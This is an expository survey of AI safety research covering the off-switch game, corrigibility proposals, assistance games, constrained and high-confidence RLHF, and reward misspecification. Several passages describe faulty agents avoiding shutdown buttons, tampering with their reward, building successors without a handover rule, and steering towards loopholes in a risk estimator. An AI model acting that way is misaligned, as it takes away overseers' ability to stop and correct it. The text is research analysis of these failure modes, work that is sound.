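A safety constraint can stop an agent from acting on its own even when doing so has higher expected utility than deferring to the human. In the off-switch game, acting at once has a 20% chance of harm, so a 5% cap on the probability of harm rules it out. Waiting leads to harm only if the action is bad and the human approves it, which has probability 0.2$e$, where $e$ is the human's error rate. Waiting meets the cap as long as $e$ is at most 25%. Above that rate the robot does nothing, whereas a robot without the cap would act without asking once the error rate passed one third.

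The cap doesn't give the robot a reason to ask, because doing nothing also satisfies it. That reason still comes from the expected value of waiting, which is at least 5 points whenever the cap permits waiting. A cap also doesn't help if the agent applies it using the same mistaken beliefs. Carey's faulty agent believes no bad outcome is possible, so it would judge that the gamble satisfies any cap on harm.

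A constraint that doesn't depend on those beliefs does better. Carey tests an agent with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to. The human orders the safe action and presses the shutdown button if the agent starts the gamble anyway. This earns 1 point from the 90% of agents that work and 0 from the rest, an average of 0.9. The rule requires only one small piece of code to be correct, instead of the whole prior and reward function.

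But the rule fails if the agent can avoid the situations in which the button works. A faulty agent will avoid them because it expects a human to occasionally press the button by mistake. Giving the agent a large reward for shutting down makes even sound agents shut down, which benefits nobody. Carey also tries giving the agent, once it reaches the button, exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the button leaves the agent slightly worse off, and fails if it leaves the agent slightly better off.

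*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can secure the desired shutdown behaviour in every environment it considers, including ones where the agent can tamper with its own reward. It instead proposes giving the agent several reward functions in strict order, with safety above the task. The safety functions rule out actions before the task function has any influence, so no gain on the task can compensate for resisting shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another approach, proposed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that doesn't rely on uncertainty about the goal. His agent has no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, so it has no reason to prevent a shutdown.

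### Handing over when the situation is new

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines uncertainty with a hard-coded rule. The agent normally pursues reward but gives control to a trusted mentor when its estimate of future reward falls too low. The mentor can be a person or another AI system, and only needs to know a safe action; it doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

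All real rewards in the proposal lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little left to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If $p$ is the probability it gives to receiving $-L$ from now on, its expected average reward is at most

$$1 - (L+1)\,p$$

The mentor takes over when the estimated value is −1 or less, which must happen once the probability of disaster, $p$, reaches $2/(L+1)$, or 5% when $L = 39$. $L$ therefore limits risk much as $\varepsilon$ does in a chance constraint, with a larger $L$ setting a stricter limit.

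The agent also hands over at random so that it can learn from its mentors. The probability of starting such a handover falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that, for a large enough $L$, the agent's own reward-seeking policy will never be the first to cause any given event that a short computer program can recognise, so if the mentors never cause a catastrophe of that kind, the agent won't either.

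This partly answers the argument about fully updated deference. The agent hands control to the mentor because a rule requires it to, whether or not it would gain from the mentor's judgment. Its prior is also broad enough that a sufficiently novel event always makes it consider disaster possible again. On a laptop, such an agent might clear caches by itself after seeing a mentor do it many times, but hand over control the first time it was about to delete a backup.

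Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the $L$ required for this protection, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an $L$ of at least $10^{30}$. Harmless novelty also triggers the handover to a mentor, which can keep the agent from achieving anything its mentors couldn't. The agent could also build a successor without the handover rule, much as Carey's agent avoids the button. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge these limits and say that no computer could run the agent exactly as they define it. They report no experiments.

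### Training assistants to cooperate

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, such as CLIPS's mazes with four possible gems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to a building task in the video game Minecraft. A person wants to build a particular house, one of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Each correct change to a block earns one point and each wrong change loses one.

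A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, barely helped. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is because an untrained assistant mostly places blocks wrongly, so it mainly learns to build little or nothing. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network learns to predict the person's next actions and the likely rewards, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan.

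They tested the assistants with a simulated person on 1,000 building tasks, using houses that weren't in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

In a study with real players, the assistant also reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned to dig out a foundation after watching someone mark the outline. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

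This is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully while unsure of a very complicated goal. It is weaker evidence about asking, because the assistant could only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing. It learned by watching and being corrected, which works in Minecraft because a wrong block loses one point and is easy to remove. If an assistant deletes the only copy of a video, a correction comes too late to save it.

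Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models this way too, instead of using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards responses that human raters prefer. They argue that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because it rewards a model for a single highly rated response. Raters may also favour a response that misleads them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading them and can gain by asking.

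That argument is about incentives, and the Minecraft experiments don't test it on language models. It would fit GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to check back with users, but training that rewards finished work could discourage questions even if no human rated the responses.

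## High-probability safety limits in language-model training

When someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, one response may refuse and explain the legal risks, while another answers in full. A rater choosing between them must weigh helpfulness against harm, and ordinary RLHF trains on the choice without recording how the rater weighed them. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used this example to argue that raters should judge independently which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. Its raters did so, and also labelled each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

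Dai and colleagues used the answers to train two Bradley-Terry models, a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. Comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so they added terms based on the safety labels to the cost model's training loss. These terms push the cost of an unsafe response above zero and the cost of a safe one below zero.

At first they wrote the safety limit as a requirement on every response, whose cost must not exceed zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for everything a model might write, so they replaced it with an expected-cost constraint:

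$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response of the model $\pi$, $R$ and $C$ are the two learned scores, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. Training alternates between updating the language model to maximise the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and updating $\lambda$. The penalty $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under, so the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty in advance.

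Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, through three rounds of this training. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find new prompts that made it misbehave. Human evaluators found the final model significantly more helpful and less harmful than the original. Alpaca is long obsolete, but later methods build on this training design.

### The same average with a different tail

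Suppose two models each answer 1,000 prompts. Every response from model A has a cost of −2. Model B gives 990 responses with a cost of −3 and ten with a cost of 97. Both models have an average cost of −2, so both meet a limit of zero on average cost. Model B's ordinary responses are slightly safer than they need to be, which offsets a severely harmful response to one prompt in a hundred when the costs are averaged. At that rate, a million requests would produce 10,000 severely harmful responses.

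A second weakness of Safe RLHF is that developers can only estimate the average cost from a sample, and the estimate may be too low by chance, especially if training has used the same prompts many times.

### HC-RLHF, step by step

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the second weakness. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses the *Seldonian framework*, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019. The developer supplies a function $g$ that is positive when a model's behaviour is unacceptable, along with a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. A Seldonian algorithm, which turns a dataset $D$ into a model, must then satisfy

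$$P\big(g(\text{alg}(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

In HC-RLHF, $g$ is the model's average cost minus a threshold $\tau$.

The first step is to split the prompts into a training set and a test set. The model never trains on the test set.

The second step is to train the model much as in Safe RLHF, but under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

$$\bar c + K s \le \tau$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average cost of the sampled responses and $s$ is their standard deviation. The factor $K$ depends on the sizes of the training batches and the test set, and on $\delta$. With batches of 128 responses, 4,000 test prompts and $\delta = 0.1$, $K$ is about 0.5. The extra margin compensates for repeatedly checking the model against the same prompts during training, and makes the model more likely to pass the test that follows.

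In the third step, the finished model answers the $m$ test prompts, and the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on its average cost:

$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is 1.28 for $\delta = 0.1$ and 4,000 prompts. If the costs have a standard deviation of 10, the margin is about 0.2. With a threshold of zero, a model with a measured average cost of −0.3 passes, but one with −0.1 fails because its true average might be above zero.

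Finally, HC-RLHF returns the model if it passes the safety test and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". The developer can then collect more data or keep the old model. The framework counts "No Solution Found" as safe, so an algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy the guarantee.

The proof is that an unsafe model can pass only if the bound $U$ falls below the model's true average cost, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This holds however the model was trained, because the test prompts are new to it.

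Training and the test give different results for model B. Its costs have a standard deviation of about 10, so with a $K$ of 0.5 its pessimistic limit is about +2.9, and training would push the model away from this behaviour. In the test, its upper bound is −1.8, so it passes easily. Training therefore discourages rare severe responses to some extent, but the guarantee depends on the test, which allows them.

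### The three models and their results

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, all small open models. Their baselines were Safe RLHF and the starting model, which had only learned to imitate example answers. For the two larger models, GPT-4o-mini compared the responses of HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 100 new prompts:

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
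|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The lead in helpfulness is fairly clear, but the lead in harmlessness is less so, since two equally harmless models would produce a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 about 6% of the time. HC-RLHF won at least 81% of the comparisons against the starting models on both criteria.

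A separate experiment with Llama varied the threshold from 0 down to −12. Safe RLHF met the thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Each result comes from a single trial. (The published algorithm compares the upper bound with zero whatever the threshold is, although the definition of $g$ subtracts $\tau$. Anyone implementing it with a negative threshold should compare the bound with $\tau$.)

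Chittepu and colleagues also checked the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, a threshold of zero and $\delta = 0.1$. All 30 candidate models passed the safety test, and none was found to be unsafe on a large held-out dataset. Because no candidate failed, the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe model.

### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, HC-RLHF doesn't return a model whose average cost, as scored by the learned cost model, is above the threshold. This guarantee doesn't bound the cost of any single response, and it doesn't show that the cost model agrees with human judgment.

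HC-RLHF limits the chance that a run returns an unsafe model to 10%, but the share of returned models that are unsafe can be much higher. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, 990 candidates are just over the safety threshold and ten are safely under it. About 99 of the unsafe candidates pass by luck, along with the ten safe ones. HC-RLHF has then returned an unsafe model in only 9.9% of runs, but 91% of the models it returned are unsafe. Retrying adds to the risk. If a developer responds to each failure by training another slightly unsafe candidate and testing it on fresh prompts, there is a 65% chance that one will pass within ten attempts.

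The bound also assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. That is usually a good approximation with 4,000 prompts, but not when almost all the harm comes from very rare responses. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's responses has a cost of 20,000 and the rest have a cost of −1, so the true average is +1. A test of 4,000 responses has a 67% chance of containing no high-cost responses, in which case the model passes with a bound of −1. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues offer as an alternative, doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it requires the developer to know the range of possible costs. Its margin in this example would be about 339, so the model would fail.

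Another assumption is that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues point out that harmful prompts may become more common after release, or users may reword them to avoid detection.

The threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed level of safety, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the terms that Dai and colleagues used to place zero between safe and unsafe responses. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the training loss unchanged but could move a model from one side of the threshold to the other. In later experiments by the same lab, which also trained the cost model on comparisons alone, the starting model had an average cost of about zero. It would have needed almost no improvement to meet a threshold of zero, even though 45% of its responses had costs above zero.

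### How many trials a safety claim needs

The 30 clean runs raise a general question of how much a record without failures can show. If a system fails with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To support a claim that the failure rate is below $p$ with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

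| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below one in a million | About 3 million |

If the 30 runs had been independent, they would have been just enough to support a failure rate below 10%. They were not fully independent, because each run drew its training data from the same pool.

To support a failure rate below 1%, a developer needs 299 trials with no failures or 473 with one. Fixing the fault and repeating the old prompts doesn't restore the original evidence, because the developer has now adjusted the system to those prompts. Three hundred rewordings of one request also provide much less evidence than 300 different requests. If the judge misses half of all failures, 299 trials with no reported failures support only a rate below about 2%.

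By the same arithmetic, HC-RLHF's limit could become a chance constraint if a harmful response had a cost of 1 and any other response had a cost of 0, because the average cost would then be the probability of a harmful response. A test with 4,000 prompts and no harmful responses would support a rate below 0.075%, whereas model B would produce about 40 severe responses and fail. A test of this size would still be far too small to support a claim of one in a million.

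To support the laptop assistant's 5% cap for users in general, a developer would need 59 clean-ups on different people's machines without a wrong deletion. That result would not show that the assistant is right about this user's videos.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weakness that model B illustrates. Its method, *Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance* (RAD), compares the new model's whole cost distribution with that of a reference model, usually the starting model.

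The comparison uses quantiles, such as $Q_\pi(0.9)$, the cost that 90% of the model's responses don't exceed. If the new model's cost at every quantile is no higher than the reference model's, the reference model's costs have *first-order stochastic dominance* over the new model's. The new model is then at least as likely as the reference model to stay below any given cost.

Many pairs of models don't satisfy this in either direction, because each has lower costs in some part of the range. RAD therefore uses a softer measure. It maximises the reward, minus the usual penalty for drifting too far from the reference model, subject to

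$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The integral adds up the improvements over all quantiles, and $\kappa$ is the total improvement the developer requires. During training, RAD samples responses, estimates the quantiles of their costs, and uses a smoothed version of the integral to work out how each response should change the model.

Chittepu and colleagues warn that this measure "does not by itself certify" dominance. For example, if model A is the reference and model B is the new model, B's cost is lower by 1 over 99% of the quantiles and higher by 99 over the rest. The maximum turns the quantiles where B is worse into zeros, so the integral is 0.99 and B passes if $\kappa$ is 0.5. B would still pass if its severe responses cost 970 instead of 97, although its average cost would then be +6.7. In that respect, RAD's constraint is weaker than a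 limit on average cost.

To rule this out, a developer also has to check the integral with the two models swapped, which adds up everything that got worse. If the swapped integral is zero, the new model's average cost is lower than the reference model's by at least $\kappa$. Chittepu and colleagues say that this integral typically approaches zero near the end of training, but the constraint doesn't require it to.

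RAD can also weight the quantiles, for example by counting only the worst 10%, as CVaR does, or by gradually increasing the weight towards the highest costs. With the CVaR weights, B's improvement over A is 0.9 and its deterioration is 9.9. A developer who looks at both numbers can therefore see the problem, but the constraint still uses only the improvement.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings, three times each. They compared the resulting models on BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harm that also supplied the training data, and on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The cost model scored the BeaverTails responses, and GPT-4o-mini picked the less harmful response to each HarmBench prompt.

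| RAD weighting | Safe on BeaverTails | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Around one high quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

On BeaverTails, Safe RLHF scored 93% and the starting model 55%. On HarmBench, Safe RLHF and every RAD version beat the starting model in at least 67% of comparisons. Only the power and exponential versions outperformed Safe RLHF by clearly more than the variation between training runs. The version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF on either test, which suggests that the gains come from emphasising the highest costs, not from the dominance measure.

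As its weights would suggest, the CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the worst tenth of responses, and the reward model rated it less helpful. The power and exponential versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. But none of these results directly measures severe responses. A HarmBench win counts the same whether a response was slightly less harmful or avoided a disaster.

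### Keeping every model safe during training

All these limits apply to the model at the end of training, but raters read responses from earlier versions, and a company may release one of those versions. *Primal-dual* methods such as Safe RLHF adjust the model and the penalty in turn, so the penalty rises only after the model has gone over the limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two such methods, which need no separate reward model, converge to a good solution, but this doesn't rule out violations during training.

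Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set a stricter requirement. Every model that runs during training must meet every safety limit, including the slightly altered copies that the method uses to find out which changes help. Their limits set a minimum average harmlessness, and the *margin* $m_i$ is how far the model is above minimum $i$. Their method, ZO-LBPG, maximises

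$$V_r(\pi) + \eta \sum_i \log m_i(\pi)$$

where $V_r$ is the expected helpfulness and $\eta$ is a small positive number. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. The resulting push away from the boundary is proportional to $\eta / m_i$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ it grows from 0.1 at a margin of 1 to 10 at a margin of 0.01.

This only works with a rough estimate of where the boundary is. At each update, evaluators first judge whether individual responses are acceptable, and ZO-LBPG uses these judgments to calculate a cautious lower estimate of each margin. It then makes many copies of the model, each altered slightly in a random direction. Evaluators compare each copy's response with the original model's response to the same prompt. Both models use the same random seed, so their responses usually differ only where the alteration affects them. ZO-LBPG uses these comparisons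 to estimate which direction improves helpfulness and how each direction affects the margins. It limits the size of the update so that no margin can shrink by more than half.

If each update's estimates are accurate with probability at least $1-\delta$, all the models produced over $T$ updates are safe with probability at least $1 - T\delta$. For this bound to give 95% confidence over 300 updates, $\delta$ must be no more than one in 6,000. The proof also requires a starting model known to be safe and a known formula linking evaluators' answers to the underlying scores. Whenever the model is close to breaking one or more limits, there must also be a change that would move it away from all of them.

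Chen and colleagues tested ZO-LBPG on Qwen2.5-3B with three random seeds. The primal-dual baseline exceeded the limit in 43.5% of its updates, with a worst margin of −0.51. ZO-LBPG never exceeded it, and its smallest estimated margin was 0.025. ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the baseline reached 2.94. In a small artificial problem with three limits, the baseline broke a limit in about two thirds of its updates. ZO-LBPG broke none, but its final reward was again lower.

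The language-model test was very limited. Chen and colleagues froze the model and trained only eight adjustable numbers. They simulated evaluators using the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. With 256 simulated evaluators per question, a run of 300 updates uses about 157 million judgments, far more than any company could collect from people. The proof suggests that halving the permitted error would multiply the main term in the number of judgments by about 256. Each limit still applies to an average, so model B could pass at every update.

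### Whether the cost model measures harm

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) criticise the cost model these methods depend on. When a rater compares two harmless responses, they must still mark one as more harmful, and training raises that response's cost. Five responses allow ten comparisons but have only five safety labels. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons therefore outweigh the labels and can move a harmless response's cost into the unsafe range.

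The comparisons don't force this outcome, because costs of −1, −2 and −3 rank three harmless responses while keeping them all below zero. The counting argument also fits poorly with the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes label terms for both responses in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. The objection applies much more strongly to HC-RLHF and RAD, which don't use the labels.

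Pandit and colleagues also find that the Safe RLHF cost model is sensitive to alarming words. In one example, it scored a response as unsafe when a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock and the response said it can't be done without a lockpick and recommended a locksmith. Their alternative, CS-RLHF, replaces the comparisons with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. On Safe RLHF's responses to XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts that separates harmless requests containing alarming words from harmful ones, the new cost model scored 0.91, the old one scored 0.07, and human judges scored 0.89.

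CS-RLHF also replaces the adjustable penalty with a fixed one, which applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\pi),\, 0\big)$$

$J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The best solution must score at least as well as the best safe model, which has no penalty, so its penalty can't exceed the extra reward it gains over that model. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, setting $\lambda$ to 100 keeps the average cost from exceeding the limit by more than 0.1. This holds only for an exact optimum, which training may not find. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate $\lambda$ by experiment. They acknowledge that their limit, too, applies to the average and not to each response.

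Human evaluators compared responses to 1,172 prompts and judged CS-RLHF's less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's less harmful 455 times. They judged CS-RLHF's more helpful 602 times and Safe RLHF's more helpful 503 times. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, CS-RLHF's own cost model classified 106 of CS-RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. This scoring favours CS-RLHF because it was trained against that cost model.

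The most useful evidence comes from human experts who reviewed responses to 1,000 prompts after both cost models had scored them:

| Responses from | Cost model | Marked safe | Unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The old cost model was far too strict, rejecting at least 628 of Safe RLHF's responses that the experts considered safe. The new model correctly labels many more responses as safe, but its "safe" labels are no more reliable than the old model's. The experts disagreed with between 5% and 10% of the "safe" labels from each model. More test prompts would narrow HC-RLHF's confidence bound but would not correct any of those errors.

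## When the probabilities themselves are wrong

On the laptop, the 3.97% risk of deleting the caches and the old builds is correct only if the assistant's model of the user is correct. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that the model is wrong, and that each of these two groups of files is then protected with probability 0.3. If the model is wrong, the plan has a 1 − 0.7² = 51% chance of deleting something the user wants kept. The total risk is

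$$0.9 \times 0.0397 + 0.1 \times 0.51 \approx 0.087$$

The plan's 8.7% risk exceeds the 5% cap, and so does the 5.7% risk of deleting only the old builds. Deleting only the caches carries a 3.9% risk, so the assistant can free 15 GB instead of 35. The original plan would meet the cap only if the probability of a wrong model were below about 2.2%. Few developers could justify a figure that low for a model based on one sentence and an old deletion.

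### A wrong model of human choice

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when an agent can infer the right preferences from a false model of how people choose. They treat a *behavioural model* as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into a policy. The exponential choice model is one example. The person really behaves according to some other function $g$. With unlimited data, the agent settles on a reward function $R_h$ that would produce the observed behaviour if its own model were true:

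$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

$R^*$ is the person's true reward function. One of their tests is whether $R_h$ and $R^*$ rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two reward functions do so exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other. The first is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The second is *potential shaping*, which adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. The third is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

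A false model is harmless, by this test, only if the person behaves as the model predicts for some reward function with the same ranking. A wrong $\beta$ passes. Someone twice as reliable as the agent assumes looks like someone with the same preferences and doubled rewards, so unlimited data would still give the right ranking. (With limited data, a wrong $\beta$ distorts the agent's confidence, and so the cap.)

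Assuming the wrong discount rate can reverse the inferred ranking of two options. Suppose a user can spend an evening watching a film, worth 1 point immediately, or sorting family photos, worth 3 points when relatives visit in two weeks. The user's rewards lose half their value with each week of waiting, so the photos count for 0.75 points and the user chooses the film slightly more often. The assistant knows that the film is worth 1 point and that $\beta$ is 1, but it assumes that rewards lose only a tenth of their value each week. To explain the same choices, it must conclude that sorted photos are worth 0.93 points, less than the film. Observing more evenings makes the assistant more confident in this mistaken estimate.

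In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure how large such errors can get. The plain numerical distance between two reward functions is unsuitable because doubling every reward gives a distant function that ranks policies the same way, while a function with tiny rewards is close to its negative, which ranks them in the opposite order. Their measure first removes differences that do not affect how policies are ranked, including differences in scale. It runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two functions rank all policies alike. A behavioural model is *ε-robust* to a given kind of error if the inferred reward function is never further than $\varepsilon$ from the true one. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

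This is a worst-case standard, because the bound must hold for every reward function under consideration. Errors in a typical task may be smaller, and a developer who can rule out most reward functions in advance has fewer cases to worry about. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews experiments by Chan and colleagues in which false models of choice produced large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more realistic. It also cites work by Freedman and colleagues on agents that are wrong about which options a person had, an error that can be catastrophic. In the laptop example, the user may have deleted some videos because the disk was full and they couldn't find anything else to delete, but the 10% probability that the videos are protected assumes the user had a free choice.

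### Preferences and biases that explain the same behaviour

The agent could try to learn both how a person chooses and what they want at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains the person's biases. A pair explains the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to some pair that explains $\pi$, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output $\pi$.

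The result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. It can reduce ordinary ambiguity. For example, an observer who can't tell which of three gems a player wants can watch the same player in other mazes. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the agent follows, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

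Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Here that fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and they show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any:

- The person has no preferences and simply behaves this way.
- At every moment, the person wants to do exactly what they are doing.
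- The person wants to avoid every action they take, and always chooses the worst one.

The proof requires a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as picking the largest of several numbers. Under the same condition, every sensible explanation has a mirror image of similar length, with both the reward and the planner reversed. A user who keeps every family video may treasure them and choose well, or may want to get rid of them and choose as badly as possible. In a single choice under the exponential model, reversing the signs of $\beta$ and all the values leaves every probability unchanged. Inference systems such as CLIPS avoid the mirror images because their designers assume that people plan towards their goals.

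Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, because they have to record the size of each human bias. If this conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity makes the problem worse by favoring the absurd explanations. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of program, a sensible explanation 20 bits longer than an absurd one starts at odds of about one to a million.

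People nevertheless read one another's wishes fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone. One such assumption would be that people who answer a direct question about their own files usually mean it, which rules out the mirror image of the user with the videos. The theorem allows the developer to build in this assumption, but the developer can't prove it from behaviour, so a claim of 95% safety always depends on some assumption of this kind.

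### A truth with no prior probability

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when the truth isn't among the agent's hypotheses. If the observations are independent draws from one source, the posterior concentrates on whichever hypotheses come closest to predicting them, so the agent becomes certain of something false.

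An assistant might assume, with even odds, that users want back either 1% or 3% of the folders it deletes, when the true figure is 10%. After 100 deletions and ten complaints, its odds are about 9,400 to 1 in favour of 3%. Because 3% is below the 5% cap, the assistant keeps deleting folders at twice the permitted risk.

The assistant would have corrected this if it had given the true rate, 10%, a prior probability of even 0.001. The posterior probability of that rate would then have been 29% after those 100 deletions and 99% after 200 deletions and 20 complaints, by which time 20 users would have lost something.

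### Searching for an underestimated risk

In the earlier example of 50 plans, each with a true risk of 8%, a planner could choose a plan because it had underestimated the risk. The underestimate tends to grow as the planner compares more plans. With the same errors of about two percentage points, the plan that looks safest has an estimated risk of 4.9% on average among ten plans, 3.0% among 100, and 1.5% among 1,000, though its true risk is still 8%. Decision theorists call this effect the *optimizer's curse*.

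The planner can correct for the optimizer's curse by treating each estimate as evidence about the true risk. Suppose true risks vary around 8% with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and estimation errors have the same standard deviation. A plan with an estimate of 4% then has an expected risk of 6%, halfway between the estimate and the average. A plan would need an estimate of 2% or lower to meet a 5% cap. A correct posterior probability already includes this adjustment, so choosing among correct posteriors adds no bias. The curse therefore affects planners who use raw estimates or a wrong prior.

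The correction also assumes that the errors are random. A planner that learns from experience can find situations where the risk estimator is consistently too low and steer towards them. Bengio and colleagues list among their open problems how to make sure that an agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the estimator. Training a language model against a learned cost model can similarly find outputs whose cost is underestimated and make them more likely.

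### Lower confidence when nothing fits

A posterior only compares the listed hypotheses with one another. An agent can also check whether the best of them fits the data. If users wanted back 3% of deleted folders, 100 deletions would lead to ten or more complaints less than one time in a thousand, so the assistant with two hypotheses could notice from that many complaints that neither was adequate.

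The agent can respond by lowering its confidence. If it infers $\beta$ along with the goal and no goal explains the person's choices, a low $\beta$ fits best. The agent then treats the choices as weak evidence, and its posterior stays near the prior. Or the agent can extend its list, as Chou and colleagues' robot arm did when it added a second box after a collision.

This works only for errors that show up in the data. For example, a user may have kept every folder more than five years old because those folders contain family photos, while the assistant considers only age and size as possible reasons. Age explains every past choice, so the estimate of $\beta$ is high and no check detects the error. When a folder of family photos from last month appears, the assistant is confident that it can be deleted.

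Longer lists of hypotheses also have limits, because a list broad enough to include every planner includes the mirror images too. The agent could reserve some probability for "none of the above", as the 0.1 in the laptop example does, but it must then guess the risk in that case. Raising the guess from 0.3 to 0.5 per group raises the plan's risk from 8.7% to 11.1%, and no evidence favours either guess.

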